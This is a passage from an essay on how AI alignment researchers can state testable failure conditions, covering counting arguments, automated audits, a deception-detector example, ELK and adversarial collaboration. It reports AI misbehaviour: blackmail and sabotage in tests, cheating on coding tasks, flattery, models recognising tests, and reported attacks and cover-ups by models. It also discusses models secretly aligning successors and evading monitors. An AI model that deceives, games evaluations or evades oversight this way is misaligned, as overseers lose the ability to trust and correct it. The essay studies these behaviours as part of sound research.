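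That reply is coherent, but it describes a flaw that no training score could reveal. To test the claim, researchers need other methods, such as interpretability tools or experiments on models in which they have planted flaws.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but that models are more likely to end up with motives built from such concepts if they understand them early in their development. This seems right, and it means Barnett's evidence counts only modestly against the core of the case.

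Some pessimists did name evidence that would shift their views. One reply from MIRI's side called the success of deep learning a large update against alignment, because the networks are so opaque, and the success of language models a small update in favour, because readable sentences might play an essential part in an AI's thinking. If so, the news in 2026 that models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down should reverse part of that small update. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's reading of its older claims, said that present models do care about people's preferences and that the question was always whether powerful ones would care robustly. "Robustly" makes the claim harder to test, but Kovarik gave it a failure condition by saying he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks without extra filters on their inputs or outputs.

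### Turner's objection

In a 2024 forum post titled "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticized the "counting argument". According to that argument, a trained model probably has an ulterior motive for behaving well in training, because many more possible goals would give it such a motive than would make it share its trainers' values. Turner thought this provided practically no evidence for the conclusion. By the same reasoning, trained networks should fail on new data, because most ways to fit a set of examples give nonsense on other inputs, but networks usually handle new data well.

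Turner objects that the same reasoning would also lead to false conclusions, not that no evidence could refute it. Hubinger and other defenders answered that possibilities shouldn't be counted equally, because training favours simple solutions, and a scheming model might be as simple as an honest one. This answers Turner's counterexample but makes the argument's conclusion depend on which goals are simplest for training to produce, which nobody has measured. Turner still worried about people deliberately turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

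### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett returned to the subject with two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and that critics say will help destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, and don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They say the chapter with the book's main argument offers parables instead of such a theory.

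Barnett and colleagues found the nearest thing to evidence in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks, flattery by ChatGPT and antisemitic outbursts by Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is recognizably human, since people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and make antisemitic remarks.

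Neither side gains much from this list, because people have done almost everything, and so a theory of "human drives" fits nearly any misbehaviour as easily as a theory of alien ones does. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to models that behave very strangely when given exotic inputs, which is a better candidate for alien behaviour. Barnett and colleagues dismiss these cases because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence's surroundings to select inputs that trip it up. That may be true, but it is an auxiliary assumption that protects their own theory, and hackers already choose such inputs for today's chatbots.

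Barnett and colleagues have a stronger objection to how the book treats friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say a model's friendliness is "just not very much evidence", because its developers trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in cookies of plotting to poison the office. The comparison is loose, since nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't count misbehaviour as support and give good behaviour no weight at all. Suppose a test would catch a model blackmailing someone with probability 0.8 if the core is true and 0.6 if it is false. If the core starts at even odds, catching blackmail raises its probability to 0.57, and a clean result must lower it to 0.33.

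Yudkowsky and Soares divide time into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They therefore have no reason to expect serious attempts yet, and Barnett and colleagues are wrong that the theory would "most naturally predict" present AIs plotting to kill everyone. The absence of such attempts doesn't count against the theory, but it doesn't support it either, because optimists expected the same.

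### An event that happens once

A reader of Barnett and colleagues objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. The objection is fair when applied to predictions of catastrophic misalignment. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst the first time its reservoir fills. Ten safe years at half capacity are weak evidence against the warning, because everyone expected them. The engineer may be right, and people who refuse to listen until the prediction has passed a test can only test it by filling the reservoir and risking the collapse.

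But the engineer can still drill samples from the concrete, measure seepage at half depth and load a scale model until it breaks. An engineer who has done none of this may be justified in asking for a delay, but not in claiming near certainty. The book's title expresses near certainty about an event with no direct precedent. Without early tests, anyone who says the dam will hold should also be less confident.

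The sharp line between "before" and "after" is one of the auxiliary assumptions that people can test, and the pessimists' record on it is poor. Barnett and colleagues reject it because technologies usually develop in steps. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through similar intermediate stages, where developers can correct mistakes as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher who commented on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, says that in the older argument AI passed the range of human intelligence almost at once, but thinks it will take 5 to 20 years.

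Defenders reply that even after practice on weak models, alignment still has to work on the one critical try. Hubinger's version of this reply doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. A misaligned model too weak to seize power could help design its successor and secretly align it with the older model's goals instead of people's. In Lakatos's terms, this is a better repair than insisting on a sharp line between weak and dangerous models, because it yields a prediction people can check now, that models will sabotage safety research when they think nobody will notice.

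### Leike and Hubinger

Optimists face the same question, since "alignment looks solvable" may also be compatible with anything that happens. Leike (2026), who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, makes the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*, relying mainly on automated audits. In each audit, one AI receives a scenario, such as a shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate AI judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. Leike also reports that some fairly simple training data cut "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmail, to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

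Leike had been worried earlier that year, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well", so he has already publicly changed his mind in response to evidence.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that Sonnet 4.5 did well on alignment tests partly because it recognized them as tests, which weakens this evidence. Leike replies that his team removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and that the final model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. That is a good reply for Opus 4.5, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

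Leike admits that all of this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models do. He still plans to hand the harder problem to a human-level AI researcher whose work people can check. He also reports little progress in supervising difficult tasks that are hard to grade, despite working on them for much of 2025. If models never acquire good research taste, he suggests training them on examples of it, or letting them try many ideas and filtering the results. These fallbacks are sensible, but they mean no single disappointment would count against the plan. The claim that alignment is "solvable" also has no deadline, so a decade of failure wouldn't strictly contradict it.

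Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published two months earlier, starts from nearly the same facts. He also considers current models well aligned, and would probably prefer Claude 3 Opus's considered values to those of a median human. Yudkowsky replied that the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to having such values. Neither described an observation that would show which of them was right.

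Hubinger's own worries are easier to test because he wrote down three of them, with probabilities of catastrophe, at the beginning of 2024.

| Way a model could become misaligned | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's assessment in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text is enough to produce it | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that people could easily detect |
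| Long training on real-world goals rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, and hardly tested yet |

Hubinger lowered the first figure because larger models trained only to predict text kept behaving like predictors, as he and others had argued they would. The change has little effect on the total. If one takes the middle of each range and treats the three risks as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 37% to 34%. Most of his worry concerns training that companies had barely begun, so good news about existing models can't reduce it much.

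Leike and Hubinger therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest. Transformer's article *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes both of them, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, as saying that nobody has yet faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people. Some researchers have changed their estimates much more. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

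Lindsey's December 2026 report of attacks and attempted cover-ups by Anthropic's models is less encouraging. It doesn't contradict Leike's figures, which came from audits of earlier models, but an optimist who counted clean audits as evidence should count these incidents too. The incidents fit Hubinger's expectation that misaligned models would get better at concealment, although people did detect them.

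Garriga-Alonso has been more explicit than Leike about what would count against his view. He said it would do so if each generation of aligned models could not keep the next one aligned, if progress kept accelerating, or if a model that seemed aligned produced false safety research without leaving signs in its reasoning. He also made a riskier prediction, that developers can train models directly against lie detectors and other monitors without teaching them to evade the monitors.

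Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger also make opposing forecasts about an experiment that Hubinger thinks is nearly feasible. Researchers would train a model for a long time on a task that rewards gathering money and influence, such as running a simulated business for profit. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would produce agents that want to protect their goals and so pretend to be aligned. Garriga-Alonso bets that a model that has first learned to let people correct its goals will continue to let them.

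## Saying in advance what would count as failure

Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger expect opposite results from the same experiment, so running it should help show which of them is right. They could still end up arguing over the result unless they agree beforehand how long to train the model, what counts as pretending to be aligned, and what each will stop believing if his prediction fails.

A usable failure condition has five parts: the claim at stake, a measure, a threshold, a date, and what the research group will drop if the claim fails. The table gives an example for an invented agenda, in which a group promises to build a detector of deceptive models, beside a vague version of the same promise.

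| Part | Usable version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector can tell models trained to deceive from honest ones, including kinds of deception its designers never saw | The detector will help with deception |
| Measure | An outside team trains 20 deceptive and 20 honest models, and the group tests all 40 without knowing which are which | Tests in realistic settings |
| Threshold | It flags at least 16 of the deceptive models and at most 2 of the honest ones | Significant progress |
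| Date | June 30, 2028, and if the group postpones the test, that counts as failure | Before the world needs it |
| What goes | The group abandons this design and stops offering it as a reason to release a model | The group will reassess its priorities |

Suppose the detector flags 11 of the deceptive models and 6 of the honest ones. It has clearly failed under the usable version. Under the vague version, the group can reply that last year's detector found only 8, that the test models were artificial, and that dangerous deception is still years away. All of this may be true, and the group can keep recommending the detector.

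The test includes honest models because a detector that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The threshold also has to allow for luck. A detector that catches 90% of deceptive models on average and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would pass this test about 88% of the time, while one that catches 60% with the same rate of false alarms would pass about 5% of the time. If the group had set the threshold at 18 out of 20, the better detector would fail more than a third of the time.

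The last part is the easiest to leave out. The group doesn't have to abandon the whole agenda if one test fails, since Lakatos would let it keep the core idea that a model's internals reveal deception and try another design. But it should state that plan before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to decide that whatever failed was only a detail. It could also commit to giving up the core idea if three designs fail in a row.

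### Registered reports in psychology

Psychology offers some evidence that committing in advance changes what researchers report. Journals normally decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results. For a registered report, reviewers judge the hypothesis and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan.

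Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The figure of 96% is hard to believe. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that such high rates of success don't fit with the field's low statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. If h is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive, then

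share of positive results = h × power + (1 − h) × 0.05

With a generous statistical power of 80%, the share of positive results would be 80% if every hypothesis were true and 42.5% if half were. An honest record of 96% would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to detect the effect. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, calls the field's record "an extraordinary winning streak".

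Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports may reduce two distortions. Journals can't reject a study for its disappointing result, and researchers can't so easily try several analyses and report the one that worked. But nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat a famous experiment they distrust. That could explain part of the gap by lowering the registered reports' 44%, but not how the ordinary papers reached 96%.

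Schäfer and Schwarz had found a smaller difference in 2019, with 64% positive results in preregistered papers and 79% in others. Their preregistered group mixed registered reports with studies whose authors had only filed a plan. Filing a plan may therefore lower the rate of positive results less than a registered report does, which adds review of the plan and a promise of publication. However, the two comparisons used different samples.

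### One counterexample is enough

Theoretical researchers can set failure conditions too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, set them for proposed solutions to a problem described in its 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose an AI predicts what security cameras will show and chooses actions that lead to good footage. A short introduction to the problem, also titled *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explains that some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The AI's prediction model might represent the tampering internally while its owners saw only the footage. The problem is how to train the model to report what it represents.

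One proposal is to train a "reporter" to answer questions about the scene by rewarding answers that people judge correct. But a reporter that predicted what a person watching the footage would believe could earn the same rewards, and it would give the wrong answer once the AI fooled the cameras. ARC counts this scenario as a failure of the proposal, even if nobody has built such a reporter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it is dissatisfied with an algorithm if it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". This standard lets ARC reject most ideas on paper and consider many quickly, but ARC admits that the method may miss strategies that would work because of some structure in real models. ARC applied the same standard to outsiders' entries in a prize competition. *ELK prize results* reports that one category of entries ran into a counterexample ARC had already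 listed, and that the best of them received an honorable mention.

ARC therefore set a very strict failure condition for each proposal in advance, though its own researchers judge what is plausible. It was less exact about what would count as failure for the agenda as a whole. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up simple situations in which misalignment seemed inevitable, so failure would still be informative. But he gave no date for judging whether it had failed. ARC also said it would keep working on such problems until it grew or became "more pessimistic about tractability", but it didn't name a result that would make it more pessimistic.

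A later theorem fits ARC's rule well. Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. This rules out all such proposals for anyone who demands certainty. It doesn't rule out methods that also use a model's internals. Nor does it show that training on behaviour usually fails, so a critic who cited it against a company that hopes only to make models honest most of the time would be attacking a strawman.

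Some recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more measurable target. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, its executive director, calls ARC's plan to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect misalignment "an ambitious bet". One part of the plan is to estimate a network's average output directly from its weights. The obvious alternative is to average the network's outputs on many random inputs, but halving the error then takes about four times as many inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that is more efficient than random sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. Researchers can check whether this advantage holds for more complicated networks. They would still have to show that such estimates help find misaligned models.

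### A bet on an unpickable lock

The clearest public failure condition in alignment concerns a mechanical lock. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed protecting society from powerful AI with software, hardware and even social institutions that carry mathematical proofs of safety. Its list of useful projects included a lock that could be proven impossible to pick.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, offered in the comments to bet that nobody would attempt the lock or that the attempt would fail. He called it a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and Ben Goldhaber agreed that it was a crux for many parts of the agenda. In a talk that October, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), he said he quite liked formal verification, the practice of proving that a design meets a precise specification, but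 objected to papers that claimed too much for it.

They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a lock that resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching copies exist.
- If the lock exists, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
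- The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance.
- If production is unclear or nobody makes a credible attempt, each gives half of his stake to charity.
- A moderator of LessWrong settles disputes, probably by deferring to a vote of the team that runs the site.

Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000, so he would break even on average with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. He later said his probability had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, since he was unsure how much AI alone might help.

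The bet was still open in early December 2026, with the first deadline less than four weeks away. In April, *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) described a lock by the engineer Shane Wighton in which turning the key moves the internal mechanism out of a lockpicker's reach. Steve Omohundro had suggested a similar design in the discussion of the bet, one that separates the part of a lock that senses the key from the part that checks it. But Goldhaber needs a formal proof as well as a mechanism.

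Both men set the condition beforehand, with a measure, thresholds, dates and an arbiter, but they didn't say what either would stop believing if he lost. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build the lock, he will have been right about people's priorities, but the result will be little evidence about whether such a lock is possible. He had offered to discuss making the bet conditional on a registered attempt, which would have tested that possibility more directly. The bet also doesn't bind Omohundro, who declined to take part because he was saying that the projects should happen, not that they would.

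Proponents can also reach a negative verdict without a bet. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post from October 2025, a supporter of formal verification treats a 2024 paper on proofs about neural networks as roughly a negative result. The computation needed for the proofs grew almost as the cube of a model's width, so a network ten times as wide would need close to a thousand times as much. The supporter calls that paper the last chance to verify neural networks in the relevant time, and now recommends formal methods as one layer of defence among several. This is a candid change of mind, and others can check the reason for it. But the post presents the judgement as retrospective, so readers can't tell how much computation the proofs had to require before they counted as a failure.

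### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI reached a similar verdict on a larger scale in December 2020, when it gave up its 2017 research directions and said they had largely failed. In January 2024 it judged that the whole field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

Few organizations admit so plainly that their main project didn't work, and MIRI changed what it did as a result. But it doesn't appear to have published a failure condition when the programme began, and it kept most of the work private, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had stopped too early or too late. Its own failure also isn't enough to support its 2024 verdict on the whole field, since other groups were using different methods.

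Critics often describe MIRI's earlier mathematical papers as a failed attempt to prove AI safe. Yudkowsky rejects this in a footnote to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), writing that mathematics can't do that even in principle and that MIRI "knew that from the start". If so, the critics are attacking a strawman. But he also refuses to explain again why MIRI published the papers, which leaves readers of the essay with no standard for judging them. A sentence in each paper stating its goal would have helped both sides.

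### Gaming, scheduling and punishment

Setting a threshold gives people a reason to meet it without achieving its purpose. The detector's designers, for example, might learn which methods the outside team uses to create deceptive models and tune the detector to those methods. A wager can also fail in the opposite way, when someone predicts an event correctly but loses on a technicality. *Mantic Monday* defines a rude term that prediction-market users have for such a person.

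Keeping the test models secret until the day of the test prevents some of this, and an arbiter can deal with cases the rules don't cover. In the discussion of the lock, one commenter wanted a definition of picking before the bet began. Another replied that any definition would have holes and that finding a good one was a large part of the project, so an arbiter should decide whether the final definition was adequate. Using an arbiter makes the outcome less predictable, but a trusted person's judgement is still harder to sway than the group's own judgement after it has seen the result.

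Another objection is that nobody can schedule a discovery. This is true, and setting a date can be an empty gesture. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team long before the four-year deadline, and Anthropic's interpretability target for 2027 refers to "most model problems" without listing them. But a group doing exploratory work can set a failure condition without predicting a discovery. It can promise to review a line of research on a certain date, as DeepMind's interpretability team does with its time limits, or give a probability, as Christiano did. It can also name early signs. Goldhaber lowered his estimate long before the deadline because he knew what should have happened by then.

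The objection about punishment is harder to answer. A group that promises 16 out of 20 and gets 11 gives its critics a clear failure to cite, while a rival that promised "significant progress" can report the same result as a success. Hatfield-Dodds said in response to another post that a record of quantified and usually accurate forecasts would make its claims much more credible. But that credibility takes time to build, and a group whose first forecast fails may not survive long enough to gain it. He has also said that loose paraphrases of his words are a strong disincentive to speaking in public, which suggests that even people who favour precise forecasts worry about how their public statements will be used.

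Registered reports deal with this problem by guaranteeing publication before anyone knows the result. Funders of alignment research could similarly pay for a grant's full term as long as the group runs the agreed test and publishes the outcome. They could also ask every applicant for a failure condition, so that vague applicants gain no advantage. Critics can help by comparing a failed prediction with what proponents of rival agendas were willing to predict. They can also state failure conditions of their own, as Hatfield-Dodds did when he staked $10,000 on his criticism. He will have to pay if the lock exists and nobody can pick it.

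## Stating the other side's view before criticising it

Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber could bet on an unpickable lock because Goldhaber agreed that much of the agenda depended on it. Few critics get such confirmation, and without it a critic can bet on a specific threshold, win, and still have refuted something the proponents never needed. Writers on argument recommend several ways of stating the other side's view first, which differ mainly in who decides whether the critic has stated it correctly.

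### Four practices

Daniel Dennett popularized four rules for criticism that he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport (EMCrit, *Anatol Rapoport's Rules*). The critic first restates the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mentions anything learned from the target. Only after that may the critic object. The Marginalian (2014) quotes Dennett as calling the rules the best antidote to caricature. Farnam Street reproduces his warning that critics who enjoy hunting for contradictions drift into uncharitable readings, which give them easy targets that usually have little to do with the real issue.

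Steelmanning takes less ceremony. The critic looks for the strongest version of the argument, repairs any weak steps, and answers the repaired version.

Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib in 2011, after the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested testing this by joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He thought passing was a real sign of objectivity, as long as the people being compared worked in the same field.

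In the fourth practice, the critic writes a neutral summary of the agenda, sends it to a proponent, and corrects it until the proponent accepts it. The critic then publishes the criticism.

| Practice | Who decides whether the statement is right | What it guards against | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport's rules | Usually the critic, who imagines the target's reaction | Caricature, and neglect of common ground | The real target might not say thanks |
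| Steelmanning | The critic | An easy win over a badly made argument | Nobody may hold the improved version |
| Ideological Turing test | Other people who hold the view | Ignorance of how believers argue | An impostor may repeat familiar phrases without understanding them |
| Approved summary | The proponent | Misstating what this proponent claims | The proponent may approve a more modest claim than they make elsewhere |

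Rapoport's four rules take time to follow. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that scientists and philosophers almost never follow the first rule and that doing so may often not be worth the time. But he finds critiques that follow it extremely useful when he wants a quick first impression of a debate.

### How a steelman can miss

EMCrit likens Rapoport's first rule to steelmanning, but the target has to recognize the restatement, whereas a steelman needs nobody's recognition.

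A critic who strengthens a claim before attacking it can refute an argument nobody made and leave the real one unexamined, just as a critic who attacks a strawman does. Suppose a group says that its monitor will catch some sabotage attempts. A critic finds this too weak to be worth attacking and builds a better case, in which a company combines the monitor with two other safeguards. If each of the three misses 10% of attempts and they fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets past them all. The critic then shows that all three tend to miss the same attempts, so the true figure is much higher. But the group never relied on independence. It hoped to catch a few attempts early and use them to find out what had gone wrong in training.

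Bensinger of MIRI argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* that steelmanning is useful on special occasions, but that people shouldn't do it in most arguments, even with someone they strongly disagree with. He would rather they investigate the subject itself and try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests. His advice fits the example, where the critic kept improving the group's claim until it became a different one.

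*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* replies to Bensinger's post and reverses both his title and his ranking of the two practices. It argues that he overlooked the main use of steelmanning, which is criticising someone's argument. When one philosophy paper attacks another, readers mostly want to know which conclusions are correct, and care less about what the other author really thinks. If the published argument is bad but a similar one is good, the critic needs to notice. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone could steelman ideas without first understanding them.

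Which version of an alignment agenda a critic has to address depends on what the critic wants to conclude. To show that a group is mistaken, a critic has to answer what the group claims. Arguing that funders should abandon the whole approach also requires considering better versions of it, because someone could soon adopt one. Carey, for example, tested possible repairs to assistance games.

### How well people can imitate their opponents

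Psychologists ran a similar test long before Caplan named his. Econlib describes a 1972 experiment in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements that typical "hawks" and "doves" would endorse. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements meant to represent their own side, and both groups rejected more of those written by opponents than of those written by allies.

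In more recent experiments, people have been better at passing as their opponents. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 American partisans each wrote at least 100 words with a randomly assigned opening, either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", so about half had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. They did no better than chance, even when the statements were written as if by members of their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

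This doesn't prove that the writers understood each other deeply. A statistical model could tell real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed in ways that the readers missed. The readers also said "real" too often and, unlike Caplan's judges, couldn't ask questions. One commenter pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and doubted that a paragraph was much harder.

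For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 1,200 people in Britain, split evenly between the two sides of disputes over veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Half of them wrote three reasons that someone on each side might give, and others rated how strongly they agreed with each reason. An argument written by an opponent passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, a summary of the research, reports pass rates of 54% to 71%. That is high, since some arguments by genuine believers would presumably fail the same test. People who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, though this doesn't show that taking the test made them more tolerant. To look for such an effect, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in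 *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people either debate or write, on their own side or the opposite one.

The results don't all agree. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people did poorly at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, and suggests that the choice of issue may matter. In Caplan's original challenge, the libertarian legal scholar Ilya Somin tried to imitate a liberal in public. He reports in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded, which he partly blamed on their knowing in advance that he was a libertarian.

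People's success at stating opposing political views is weak evidence that critics of alignment agendas understand their targets. Nearly everyone in America has heard Republicans and Democrats explain themselves for years, but few people outside a group of ten researchers have heard its theory of impact, and the group may never have written it down. In a better test, several members of the group and the critic would each write a page on why the group's method should work. Other members would then question all the writers and try to identify the critic. They could ask which failed experiment worries the writer most, since stock phrases are little help in answering that. Someone would have to rewrite all the pages in one style first, because members of a small group may recognize one another's prose.

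### Opponents who design a test together

Understanding the other side's argument doesn't settle who is right. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree also design a study together. The psychologist Cory Clark explained in slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022) that they have to choose methods both sides consider fair, commit to which results would count against each view, and publish the findings whatever they are.

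Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, nearly all in the behavioural sciences. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project of similar size, mainly because the two sides had to agree on methods before starting. Serious quarrels were rare. Most rated the result better than their other work, and nobody rated it worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, though nine of those only in the right circumstances.

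Satisfaction was high, but only about 34% of the collaborators reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no change and 41% gave a complicated answer. None said that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough. Some of them must have judged the results too favourably to themselves, unless the people whose views did worse didn't answer the survey. That is possible, because the researchers contacted 87 people and heard back from nobody who had abandoned a project. A group can therefore infer little from the high satisfaction about its chances of finishing a project.

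Agreeing on a test can also make the test less useful. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, and warns that insisting on a test for which every theory makes a prediction may produce one that is peripheral to all of them. When a test is peripheral to a theory, any prediction needs extra auxiliary hypotheses, so the theory's supporters have little confidence in it and little reason to doubt the theory if the prediction fails. Supporters of interpretability and of chain-of-thought monitoring could easily make this mistake by agreeing on a convenient lie-detection task that neither agenda depends on.

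### Worried and unworried forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried adversarial collaboration on the risk from AI itself. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, and two were specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

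They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small drop in the worried group's estimates had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Six members of the group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to attract attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

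Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Some of the groups' forecasts were also closer than outsiders might have expected. Both put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at roughly 90%. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%. But the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

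The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would worry more if this happened, and the worried group would worry less if it didn't. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

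That looks like little progress for so many hours, but the answer to a question can't be expected to bring two sides closer if they give it the same odds and their forecasts are consistent. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and a skeptic puts it at 1%, and both see a 20% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous capabilities. If evaluators find them, the worried person would move to 33% and the skeptic to 3%. If they don't, the two would move to 23% and 0.5%. The gap would be 30 points in the first case and 22.5 in the second, which averages 24 when weighted by the odds, the same as now. For the answer to be expected to narrow the gap, the two sides also have to disagree about what it will be, which is why Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger's opposite forecasts about one experiment are valuable.

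Many of the two groups' other cruxes didn't overlap. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A critic who spent a year on alignment progress might persuade no skeptics. The skeptics said demonstrations would affect them more than theory, so they would be worth asking again now that Anthropic has reported attacks by its models on real computer systems.

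The institute had recruited the skeptics from a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, and some of the short-term forecasts made there have since been checked. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both the specialists and the superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. This is a reason to doubt the skeptics' sense of how fast AI moves, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe, since someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about where it leads.

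### Hubinger's summary of Olah

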